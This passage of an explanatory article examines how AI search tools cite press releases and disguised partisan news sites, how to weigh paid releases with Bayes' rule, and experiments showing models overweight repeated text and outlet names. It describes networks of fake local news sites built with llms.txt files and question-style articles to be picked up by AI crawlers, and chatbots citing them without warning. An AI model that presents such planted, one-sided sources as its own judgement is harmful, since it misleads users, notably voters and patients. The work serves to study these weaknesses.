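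Small errors of this kind matter because journalism made up 27% of Muck Rack's links in May, about 25 times the share of releases. If one in 25 of the links filed under journalism led to an unlabelled release, the true share of releases would be double the reported 1.1%. Neither company tried to count news stories that reporters had built from releases. If the 19% rate that the Cardiff researchers found in British newspapers applied here, about 5% of all Muck Rack's links would lead to such stories. The Cardiff sample is old and British, so this is not an estimate, but it gives an idea of how much the 1.1% could leave out.

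Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Muck Rack sells to communications teams that earn press coverage, and its chief executive, Greg Galant, calls the results "validation" for them. BuzzStream also advises its readers to seek coverage instead of relying on releases. Both companies benefit from a low figure for paid text, while GetCited, which sells article placements, benefits from its 86% figure for commercial sources. Without inventing any data, a company can change its result a great deal through its choice of questions, categories and headline. Still, Muck Rack and BuzzStream used different prompts and both found few links to distribution services, so that finding is probably sound for the kinds of questions they asked.

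### From links to answers

A user reads an answer, not an average link. If a share *p* of citations are press releases, and each citation is independent of the others, an answer with *n* citations contains at least one release with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Muck Rack's May edition, ChatGPT averaged five citations per answer and Gemini averaged eight. Claude gave citations in only 55% of its answers, but averaged 13 in those answers. A long research report might have 100 citations.

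| Share of citations that are releases | 5 citations | 8 citations | 13 citations | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (BuzzStream, without company newsrooms) | 1% | 2% | 3% | 22% |
| 1.1% (Muck Rack, May 2026) | 5% | 8% | 13% | 67% |
| 6% (Muck Rack, December 2025) | 27% | 39% | 55% | 99.8% |

Even a share that sounds negligible could therefore put a release in two out of three long reports. But that estimate treats citations as independent, which is a poor assumption because all the citations in an answer come from searches on the same question. If one search result is a release about a new product, the next may well be a copy of it. The rate also varies with the kind of question. Muck Rack found releases almost entirely in answers about industry trends, at 3.5 times the rate in answers to "best of" questions.

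If 22% of the citations were releases for one question in 20, and none were for the other 19, the average would still be 1.1%. Only about 5% of 100-citation reports would then contain a release, rather than 67%, but each of those would contain about 22. Clustering therefore makes the typical report safer than the table suggests and a few reports much worse.

A figure in the full May report offers only doubtful evidence that the clustering is strong. Muck Rack's *2026 AI“阅读习惯”洞察报告* (2026), a copy on a Chinese document-sharing site, reports that about 1% of responses to industry trend questions contain a release. Yet if 1.1% of links were releases, Muck Rack's average numbers of links would imply between five and eight releases per hundred answers. Both figures can hold only if the few answers that cite releases cite at least five each, which would often be all of their links. It seems more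 likely that one of the percentages describes links rather than answers, in which case it isn't evidence about clustering.

Link counts also leave out pages that an agent read but didn't cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands become visible in AI search, cautions against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval. It points to work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited. An agent could take its description of a smart ring from a press release and cite only a retailer, and every count described so far would miss the release.

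### Election questions and disguised news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions involving 12 sites that looked like local news outlets, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Its analysts published the results in Politico on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the answer itself, though other links sometimes followed.

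The reported percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its 24, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in nine and Grok in seven. With samples this small, the one-answer difference between Copilot and Claude is not meaningful. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to attribute to chance. The firmest result is that almost no answers included a warning, since this held across all seven chatbots.

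Unlike a press release, the text on these sites doesn't need a paid distribution service, because the backer publishes it directly under the name of a news outlet. The Alaska Navigator, for example, calls itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier". *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (Legum, 2026) traces it to One Nation, the group in the title. In June the site ran an article without a byline about Senator Dan Sullivan's push for tougher penalties as fentanyl deaths rose. An agent reading it would face much the same problem as with an unlabelled release, because the text benefits someone whose name isn't on it.

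Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often during the period. If volume explains the gap, a company could presumably get cited more often by issuing more press releases, although the audit did not test this.

NewsGuard benefits financially from evidence that chatbots fail to warn their users, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also chose questions to which these 12 sites were relevant, so the 48.2% is a reasonable measure for questions of that kind but would greatly exaggerate the rate for election questions in general.

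NPR, the US public radio network, ran a similar test a month later and found a lower rate for ChatGPT, though still about half of its answers. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. A security firm, VisionHeight, had identified 37 sites that mostly promoted Democratic candidates. Someone had set them all up on September 15 and registered all but one within eight minutes. The sites explicitly allowed AI crawlers, and many of their articles were written as questions and answers. Each site also had an llms.txt file, which most websites lack, listing its articles in plain text that software can read easily.

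On October 22 and 23, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. ChatGPT presented the comparison as its own judgement, which comes close to an endorsement. All 16 of the Beacon's published stories were about McCann. NPR initially asked each question only once. When it later repeated one of them five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but didn't always repeat the claim about McCann's plan.

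Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven of the questions. It may not have received the pages by the time of NPR's test, so this result does not show that it weighs sources better than the other chatbots. In early October, VisionHeight had seen at least one of the sites on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, an established election reference. But Google told NPR that it had found a violation of its policies and taken "swift action", and its AI features draw on its search rankings.

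A different test by NPR and NewsGuard gives some reason for optimism. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines when asked about false narratives. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled sites at largely similar rates, so a chatbot can cite a dubious source and still give a better answer than a list of links would. Foreign propaganda is an easier case, though, because other writers have often rebutted a well-known false story, whereas few people will have rebutted the Kalamazoo Beacon's account of a candidate's affordability plan.

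### Academic audits

University researchers have less reason than PR firms to favor one kind of source. But they seldom count press releases separately, so their work provides only indirect evidence of how often AI answers cite paid or disguised sources.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examines the sources that four AI search engines cited for 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram's detector. About 16% of the unique sources contained text that the detector classed as AI-generated, and the share was highest for environmental questions. That figure counts each source once, however often the engines cited it, so the share of citations could be very different. AI authorship is also weak evidence that a source was paid for, because a company can pay a person to write its release and an unpaid blogger can use a chatbot.

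Other audits show how much citations vary between AI systems. *From Prompt to Recommendation* summarises Yang's 2025 analysis of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. Citation patterns differed by provider, although all three providers' systems concentrated their citations on certain sources. The same summary covers a 2026 audit by Grossman and colleagues, who found little overlap even among Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. An average across providers may therefore describe none of them well, as BuzzStream's newsroom figures for ChatGPT also suggest.

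*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades sources directly instead of sorting them by type. It scored 3,996 sources from eight language models, Google Search and three AI search tools, using 100 questions that included shopping queries. Its eight measures include objectivity, factual accuracy and accountability. Such grading could catch a one-sided release that a count based on web addresses had classified as news. It would work less well on HealthyCareMaster's release, where the figures are accurate and the problem is which device they describe.

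*Verified Misguidance* (2026) objects that such schemes treat quality as a fixed property of a page, when the same page can suit one question and not another. This is also a fair criticism of the link counts, since BuzzStream's 0.21% would include both an answer that cited a release for a product's launch date, for which it is a good source, and one that cited it as proof that the product worked.

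The address in a citation is a weak guide to the text behind it, partly because the page may be a copy of an article from another site. A count that sorts citations by address puts the copy in the category of whichever site hosts it. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review that AI search tools were citing copied articles. OpenAI, Google and the other companies have since replaced most of the models tested, but the problem may remain. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* still lists a preference for copies over originals among chatbots' faults.

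### Where little else has been written

An agent is more likely to cite a press release when little else has been written about a product. For a ring from a company nobody has reviewed, the release may be most of what the agent finds. A release has little chance of being cited in a comparison of Sony and Bose headphones, because the agent will find years of reviews, tests and complaints about them.

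Press releases can reach a model far more often when little else has been written about a product. Suppose a search engine gives the model eight pages, picked at random from those about the product. If two of 200 pages are releases, the model will receive an average of 0.08 releases per search, or about one every 12 searches. If there are only ten pages and six are copies of a release, it will receive about five copies per search. The second product has three times as many release pages as the first, but the model receives them 60 times as often. Real search engines don't pick at random, and many remove duplicates, but they can only return independent reviews if someone has written them.

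The large counts contain few questions like this, so HealthyCareMaster's customers would learn little from either average. BuzzStream looked only at major brands, and acknowledges that these probably attract more press coverage than smaller ones. It also used no prompts with a local angle, which may be why local news sites supplied just 0.18% of its news citations. Muck Rack's sample prompts include some obscure firms, but many more concern well-known companies such as Cartier, eBay and Royal Caribbean.

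The NPR test comes closer to their situation. For five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network's Wolverine State Report every time. Reporters probably write far less about city council candidates than about candidates for Congress, so a site with a few tidy articles on each council candidate would have little competition. The invented Apollo-9 wristband was the extreme case, because every page about it was promotional.

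Far fewer than 25 million links would be enough to measure this properly. A researcher could take a few hundred products that small companies announced through paid releases, ask several agents whether each one works, and trace every cited page to its author. The result would almost certainly be higher than 1.1%, though we can't tell from the existing evidence by how much. Until somebody does this, an agent would do better to judge its exposure from its own search results, particularly from how many were written by someone other than the seller.

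## What a paid release is evidence for

An agent that recognises a paid release still has to decide how far to believe it. That depends on how much more likely the company would be to issue the release if the claim were true than if it were false. If the company would have issued the same text either way, the release is not evidence for the claim. But if the company would have kept quiet about a product that didn't work, its announcement deserves a good deal of weight, even though it paid for publication.

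### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reader should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. Let C stand for "the claim is true" and R for "this release appeared". P(C) is the probability of the claim before the release, and P(R | C) is the probability that the release would appear if the claim were true. Then

P(C | R) = P(R | C) P(C) / [P(R | C) P(C) + P(R | not C) P(not C)]

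Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, use the rule in this form to estimate the chance that a stock-market article is deceptive. For press releases the odds form is easier to work with. Writing the same equation for "not C" and dividing the first by the second cancels the long denominator:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

The left side is the odds on the claim after reading the release. On the right, the first bracket is the odds beforehand and the second is the likelihood ratio.

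Suppose a company announces that its glucose monitor is 85% accurate (the numbers here are illustrative). Before reading the release, an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the monitor is as accurate as claimed, which is odds of 3 to 7. There is a 90% chance that the company would make the claim if the claim were true, and a 60% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, or a 39% chance.

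Suppose the agent then finds a test by a laboratory with no stake in the device. The laboratory would report this accuracy with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't, a ratio of 9. The test alone would raise the agent's belief from 30% to 79%. Together, the release and the test have a ratio of 13.5 and would raise it to 85%, if the laboratory didn't rely on the company's data. A second copy of the release adds no evidence, because a feed would have copied it whether or not the claim was true.

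Most of the uncertainty is in the 0.6, the chance that the company would make the claim even if it were false. The table varies that number and keeps the others fixed. The last column gives the agent's belief if the company had published no such accuracy figure.

| Chance of the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the release | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
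| 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 79% | 5% |

A company that would almost never make a false claim deserves as much weight as the laboratory. Payment isn't part of the formula, but it shows that the company wanted readers to see the claim, which is a reason to set the chance of a false claim higher. In the 0.6 row, silence is much more informative than the announcement. A seller has a strong reason to publish a good figure, so an agent should notice when a release about a medical sensor doesn't include one.

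False claims are also more likely where they are harder to expose. The accounting researcher Moss studied fake stock articles and found that their writers "choose firms that are hard to understand" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). The product's market matters too. Roush (2026), in *Study*, reports that Chainstory classed the projects behind 62% of 2,893 cryptocurrency releases as "high risk" or "scam". An agent reading another cryptocurrency release should start from a lower prior and use a lower ratio.

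This gives a standard for judging agents. An agent that raised its probability for the claim from 30% to 80% on the release alone would be treating the company's claim as if it were the laboratory's result. One that lowered it to 5% because it saw a distributor's name would be making the opposite mistake. Agents rarely state probabilities, but whether they write "the company claims" or "the device measures" roughly indicates how confident they are.

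### Sorting the claims in a release

One release can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. It is strong evidence that the company announced a glucose monitor. The release might appear with probability 0.9 if the company had announced one and 0.001 if it hadn't, since somebody would have to forge the release. That likelihood ratio of 900 would raise even a 30% belief to 99.7%.

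An agent therefore needs to weigh each claim in a release separately, according to how much the issuer's interests bear on it. In the table below, the examples about revenue, rivals and leadership are invented, and the others come from the glucose releases by HealthyCareMaster and KOS AI.

| Kind of claim | Example | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Something was announced | HealthyCareMaster announced a smart ring | Nearly conclusive, unless an impostor had a motive to forge it |
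| Admission against interest | The ring "is not a medical device" | High, because the seller gains little by inventing it |
| Figure with legal liability | A listed company's quarterly revenue | High for the figure, lower for the impression it leaves |
| Performance claim | "91.3% classification accuracy" | Modest, because the seller wants to say it either way |
| Statement about a rival | "Competing sensors drift within a week" | Low, because the seller gains from it and has less direct knowledge |
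| Superlative | "The world's leading wellness ring" | Almost none, because nearly any seller could write it |

The wording of a claim can move it from one row to another. "The world's leading ring" has no clear test, but "the first ring that the FDA authorised to measure glucose" does, and the regulator could contradict it. HealthyCareMaster's admission that its ring is not a medical device probably helps protect the company from regulators, so it isn't purely against the company's interest. It is still good evidence that the ring has no medical authorisation, because a company with authorisation would almost certainly advertise it.

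Legal liability should make false statements rarer, but it doesn't ensure that a release is complete. The best evidence comes from drug companies. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why, and for years it kept most of these letters confidential. FDA researchers, who had access to them, compared each statement in all 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' releases. According to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason for FDA rejection*, the releases matched 14% of the FDA's statements, and for 18% of the letters the company issued no release.

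In seven letters, the FDA rejected drugs because patients who took them had died at a higher rate than patients in the control groups. Only one of those companies mentioned the higher death rate in a release (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015). Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends earlier in the process when it declines to review an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had made public 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

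These studies counted omissions, so they don't show how often companies wrote something false. But they can be used to estimate a rough likelihood ratio for a release that doesn't mention a concern. According to the FDA, companies left out 85% of its safety and efficacy concerns. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the FDA raised a particular safety concern about a rejected drug, and the company's release doesn't mention one. The probability of that omission is 0.85 if the FDA raised the concern and about 1 if it didn't. The agent's belief that there was no such concern should therefore rise only from 50% to 54%.

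Disclosure may have improved since the FDA began publishing the letters in July 2025. Debevoise & Plimpton's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns companies that investors can now compare their statements with the FDA's much sooner, and may sue over differences. PharmaVoice reports that Ascelia, which makes a contrast agent for liver scans, first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. Days after the FDA posted its letter, the company gave a more specific account. The letter criticised how Ascelia had obtained a second reading of its study images after the first readers didn't find the product superior.

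One case doesn't establish a trend, and according to RSM, the FDA suspended publication in April 2026 after a petition from an anonymous drug company, then later resumed it. Still, a claim in a release deserves more weight if the issuer knew that a regulator would soon publish the facts.

### How often university releases exaggerate

Nobody seems to have measured how often paid releases in general are accurate. The closest large study covers press releases from British universities, which want publicity for their research but weren't paying for placement. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health-related releases, issued by 20 leading universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 resulting news stories.

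The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration. A release might give readers more direct advice than the article did. It might present a correlation as causal, for example by changing "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". Or it might present a result in animals or cells as if it applied to people. Each rate covers only the releases where that kind of exaggeration could arise.

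| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after a faithful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% |
| Animals or cells to humans | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% |

The exaggeration rates depend heavily on the definition. The researchers used a seven-point scale for causal language and counted a move from "associated with" to "might increase" as exaggeration, which gave a rate of 33%. A later analysis of the same 2011 releases counted only "can cause" and outright causal statements, and found 19%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that the link between exaggerated advice in releases and in news did not replicate, probably because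 advice for the public can legitimately differ from advice in a journal.

The result for causal claims is firmer. Bratton and colleagues compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after the original study had embarrassed the universities' press offices. In both periods, news stories were much more likely to overstate a cause when the release had done so. The share of releases that overstated a cause fell from 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%), but the intervals overlap and the drop could be chance.

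These rates measure how far the releases departed from the journal articles, not how often they were wrong. Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40% of the 168 articles they examined already made causal claims from correlational data, so a release can repeat its source faithfully and still mislead.

Universities may not have exaggerated on purpose. Bratton and colleagues think most overstatement comes from trying to be clear and striking. Exaggerating also brought no detectable gain in news coverage, since about half of the releases were covered whether or not they exaggerated. So an agent can't assume that an issuer with honest intentions has described its results correctly. Companies that sell a product have more to gain from exaggerating than universities do, and often there is no journal article to check their releases against. Their rates of exaggeration could well be higher, but we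 can't tell from this evidence by how much.

The last column of the table shows why an agent shouldn't simply prefer news to releases. Even when the release was faithful to the journal article on causal claims, 18% of the news stories overstated the result. In those cases, an agent would have done better to use the university's release, and better still to use the journal article.

### Secretly paid stock articles

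Independent contributors write about shares on investment websites such as Seeking Alpha. A public relations firm offered one of them, Rick Pearson, a fee to promote certain stocks without disclosing the payment. He went undercover instead and gave his findings to the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. The SEC's *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors* (2017) announced charges against 27 firms and individuals. According to the SEC, more than 250 articles falsely stated that the company being promoted had not paid the writer, and one writer posed as a fund manager with almost 20 years' experience. A denial of payment is therefore poor evidence that a writer was not paid, because a secretly paid writer has more reason to include one than an honest writer does.

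Kogan and colleagues obtained 171 of the paid articles, covering 47 listed companies, and compared them with 334 unpaid articles by the same 20 authors. One paid article, from September 2013, promoted Biozone's new drug delivery method to investors as a way for the company to sell reformulated drugs more cheaply. According to the SEC, the company had given up in mid-2012 on developing an injectable drug with the technology.

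It is less clear how many of the other articles were false. Kogan and colleagues call them all "fake" and say that the writers knew the information was incorrect. But Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Files Enforcement Actions Against Multiple Defendants In "Trolling-Type" Scheme* (2017) notes that in its April 2017 cases the SEC alleged only concealed payment, not misstatements about the companies. Kogan and colleagues also concede that a deceptive article could turn out to be mostly right, for instance if a company's earnings rose unexpectedly. The collection shows what hidden payment looks like, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of false claims.

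After a paid article about one of the smallest companies, its share price rose by an average of 8% over six months, but within a year it had fallen to 2.5% below where it started. This is indirect evidence that the articles were too optimistic on average. However, the companies often issued press releases and filings around the same time, so the articles may not have caused all of the rise and fall. The articles were also part of schemes to push up share prices, which makes them a more extreme case than a typical product release.

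The researchers' attempt to recognise the paid articles by their style gives a likelihood ratio from real data. Their software scores features such as how often a writer says "I", which liars tend to avoid. It flagged 17 of the 171 paid articles and one of the 334 unpaid ones:

P(flag | paid) / P(flag | unpaid) = (17 / 171) / (1 / 334) ≈ 33

A flag multiplies the odds that an article is deceptive by about 33, while the absence of a flag multiplies them by only 0.9. The 33 is probably too high, because the researchers calibrated the software on these same articles and the figure depends on a single false alarm. Even strong evidence of deception can leave a lot of doubt when deception is rare. Among 203,545 Seeking Alpha articles, where deception was much less common than in the small sample, flagged articles had an average 45% probability of being fake.

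### Hoax releases

A release is nearly conclusive evidence that a company announced something only if the company issued it. On September 13, 2021, GlobeNewswire distributed a fake release saying Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency litecoin as payment. Litecoin rose by as much as 33%, according to Time, then lost most of the gain. Walmart (2021) said it had no relationship with Litecoin and had not known about the release. In Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'*, GlobeNewswire says that someone had used a fraudulent account, that this had never happened before, and that it had tightened its checks.

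Other services have also distributed fake releases. SecurityWeek reported on a PRWeb release announcing Google's purchase of the wireless company ICOA for $400 million, which ICOA's chief executive called "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *Fake Claim That OpenAI Has a New Billion Dollar Investor Mysteriously Appears* describes how a fake release about a $1 billion investment in OpenAI reached the London Stock Exchange's website, and how a copy stayed up on the distribution service AccessWire after the exchange removed it.

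David Hume argued in his 1748 essay on miracles that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous, and this is the right test for such cases. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that on a given day the chance of Walmart announcing a litecoin partnership is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of somebody forging such an announcement is 1 in 200,000. The release then has a likelihood ratio of about 200,000, but there is still a one-in-three chance that it is a forgery. Hardly anyone would forge the launch of an obscure smart ring, so a release announcing one is much better evidence. An agent should be most careful about authenticity when an announcement is surprising and could move a price.

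News agencies can also be fooled by fake announcements. On November 22, 2016, Bloomberg's Paris office received an email that seemed to come from the French construction company Vinci. It announced that an internal audit had uncovered accounting irregularities and a net loss, and that Vinci had dismissed its finance chief. According to the Cour de cassation's *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), the email arrived at 16:05 and Bloomberg sent out its first dispatch at 16:06:04. Vinci's shares fell by 18.28%. Bloomberg began deleting and correcting its dispatches about eight minutes later, and Vinci published its denial at 17:02.

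The forged release that Bloomberg published looked almost exactly like a real one from Vinci, except for a different web address and a wrong phone number for the spokesman, according to The Hill's *Bloomberg News fined $7.6M for publishing hoax report*. The French markets regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million. An appeal court reduced the fine to €3 million, and France's highest civil court upheld that amount in 2024. According to Batinfo, the highest court accepted that Bloomberg had neither profited nor meant to mislead anyone, but held that the news agency should have questioned whether the text was authentic.

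The hoax also shows that an agent needs to know who issued a release before it can treat the release as an admission against interest. Vinci was very unlikely to invent an accounting scandal about itself, so a genuine release reporting one would have been excellent evidence. But someone who stood to gain from a fall in Vinci's share price had good reason to invent the scandal.

In November 2025 a false report that an investment firm would buy Papa Johns for $65 a share helped push the company's stock up by more than 18%. Hunterbrook's *$PZZA Gate* traced the earliest version it could find to BusinessMole, which credited a feed that invites businesses to pay to "get featured". ABC Money, a site with no connection to ABC News, carried the story next, and Barron's and Seeking Alpha cited ABC Money. A fund affiliated with Hunterbrook was betting that the stock would fall, so its debunking is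 self-interested too, and deserves belief mainly because other evidence supported it. Bloomberg found a source who denied that any talks had taken place, and neither Papa Johns nor the supposed buyer had announced a deal.

### What an agent loses by discounting

The best argument against discounting releases is that companies know things nobody else does. HealthyCareMaster knows what its ring costs, when it will ship and which sensor is inside. An outside reviewer would have to ask the company or take the ring apart. An agent that discounted everything in the release because of who wrote it would wrongly reject many claims.

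Philosophers disagree about how much trust testimony deserves by default. Hume thought people should trust it only as far as experience shows that such witnesses tell the truth. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought people are right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Both views support similar caution about a paid performance claim, because the seller's interest is part of the witness's record on Hume's view and a reason for doubt on Reid's. They differ more about the ring's price or the sensor inside it, where the company has little motive to lie. Reid's approach suits those claims better, since an agent that demanded a track record from every small company could tell users very little about new products.

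The stock scandal shows how indiscriminate distrust can become. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, found that after the SEC's investigation became public, small investors traded less on all the news on these platforms, including legitimate news. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%. Their 2019 version also reports that readers used the words "fake" and "fraud" more often in their comments, but these words did not predict which articles were fake. Trading less is not quite the same as believing less, but an agent that had learned only that paid text is dangerous could easily become just as indiscriminate.

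Part of the objection is answered by the likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is above 1, so the release in the example raised the agent's belief. An agent can also preserve the information by citing the release as the issuer's statement. The sentence "HealthyCareMaster says that its ring monitors blood glucose" is true whether or not the ring works, and it shows the user who is making the claim.

Attributing a claim isn't always enough. Attributing the release's claims to Walmart would have been wrong, because Walmart never made them. An agent can also use attribution to avoid the question. A person with diabetes who asks whether the ring works doesn't learn much from hearing that its manufacturer says so, and may well take the agent's mention of the claim as a mild endorsement. A useful answer would add that the FDA has authorised no such device. The manufacturer's statement would be enough if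 the question were about the ring's price.

How sure an agent needs to be also depends on what the user will do with the answer. Relying on a claim makes sense only if the odds that it is true exceed the harm from being wrong divided by the benefit from being right. Suppose that trusting a bad glucose monitor when choosing an insulin dose would do 20 times as much harm as trusting a good one would do good. The odds would then have to be better than 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. In the example, the company's release and the independent laboratory's test together brought the agent to only 85%. That might be enough for somebody curious about how their body reacts to breakfast, but the agent should still tell the person with diabetes not to use the monitor to choose insulin doses.

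## How language models weigh one source against another

If a search returns both the FDA's warning and HealthyCareMaster's release, an agent's answer depends on how much weight the model gives each. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models follow the likelihood-ratio standard only loosely. Models give institutions more weight than strangers and can discount a speaker with an obvious stake, but they are also swayed by repetition, a familiar masthead and the vocabulary of a research report.

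### Newspapers that don't exist

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented the facts and sources so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 conflict pairs. Each prompt showed two tables that disagreed about one detail and asked the model which value was right.

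A table could come from a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a named person. To measure how much the sources mattered, the researchers compared the model's answers with and without them:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Here C is a prompt with the two tables and no sources, and C′ is the same prompt with a source named for each table. P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A, rescaled so that P(A) and P(B) add up to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government agency supports A and a private person supports B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the value itself. Models also tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged over all the pairs.

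All 13 models preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". In the combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second, followed by people and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. They could not tell from the prompts which value was true, yet most rarely abstained when the researchers gave them that option.

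This ranking is a sensible default, since a civil registry is probably a better source for somebody's date of birth than a random account. But the newspapers in the experiment had never published anything. The models had only a name to go on, such as "Melvidra News Press", and gave it more weight than a person's name. A company whose release appears under the Mammoth Times name could get the same benefit, as could whoever set up the Kalamazoo Beacon. An automatic feed publishes a release whether or not it is true, so the newspaper's name shouldn't add any weight to it.

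Schuster and colleagues did not include companies among their sources, so we can't tell how much less weight a model would give HealthyCareMaster's release if it appeared under the company's own name. The ranking is reassuring in one respect for the person with diabetes, because a model with these preferences would tend to favour a warning from the FDA, a government agency, over a release on a newspaper's site, at least if each appeared once.

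### A second copy

Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the models' ranking of sources. The researchers set a government agency, the most preferred source, against social media users, the least preferred, and gave the users' side extra support in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in preference | Shift that the evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Some, if the users are independent |
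| The same two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points | The same as with two copies |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points | None |

Repeating a text influenced the models much more than attributing it to a second person did. When one user's table appeared twice in the prompt, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, although the repetition added no new source or information.

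The figures for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, can be converted only roughly into likelihood ratios, because they are averages over many pairs. When one table came from a government agency and the other had no source, the model's answers moved 29.6 points towards the agency. Starting from 50%, that would be a probability of 79.6%, or a likelihood ratio of about 4. Repeating the table without a source moved the preference back by 45.9 points, to a probability of about 34% for the agency's value. The extra copy therefore had the effect of evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 8, when an exact copy should have a ratio of 1.

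The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of each source and that simple repetition "should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

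L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The left-hand term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's, and the right-hand term penalises the student for changing its answer because of a repeated table. The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

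The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency over no source. By the same rough conversion, the ratio for an extra copy falls from nearly 8 to about 1.5. But the researchers tested this on one small model with exact copies of short tables. The method may not help when several sites have each reworded the same release.

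### The names of real outlets

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and several small Llama and Qwen models. It used real news outlets, journals and online shops, which have reputations that invented ones lack. The study measured stated preferences by asking the model which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. It measured preferences in use by showing the model two versions of the same story under different outlets' names and asking which story was better by those standards.

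Agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and kinds of source. Schuster and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked their models directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the preference shown in its answers. Asking a model whether it trusts press releases is therefore a poor way to predict how it will use them.

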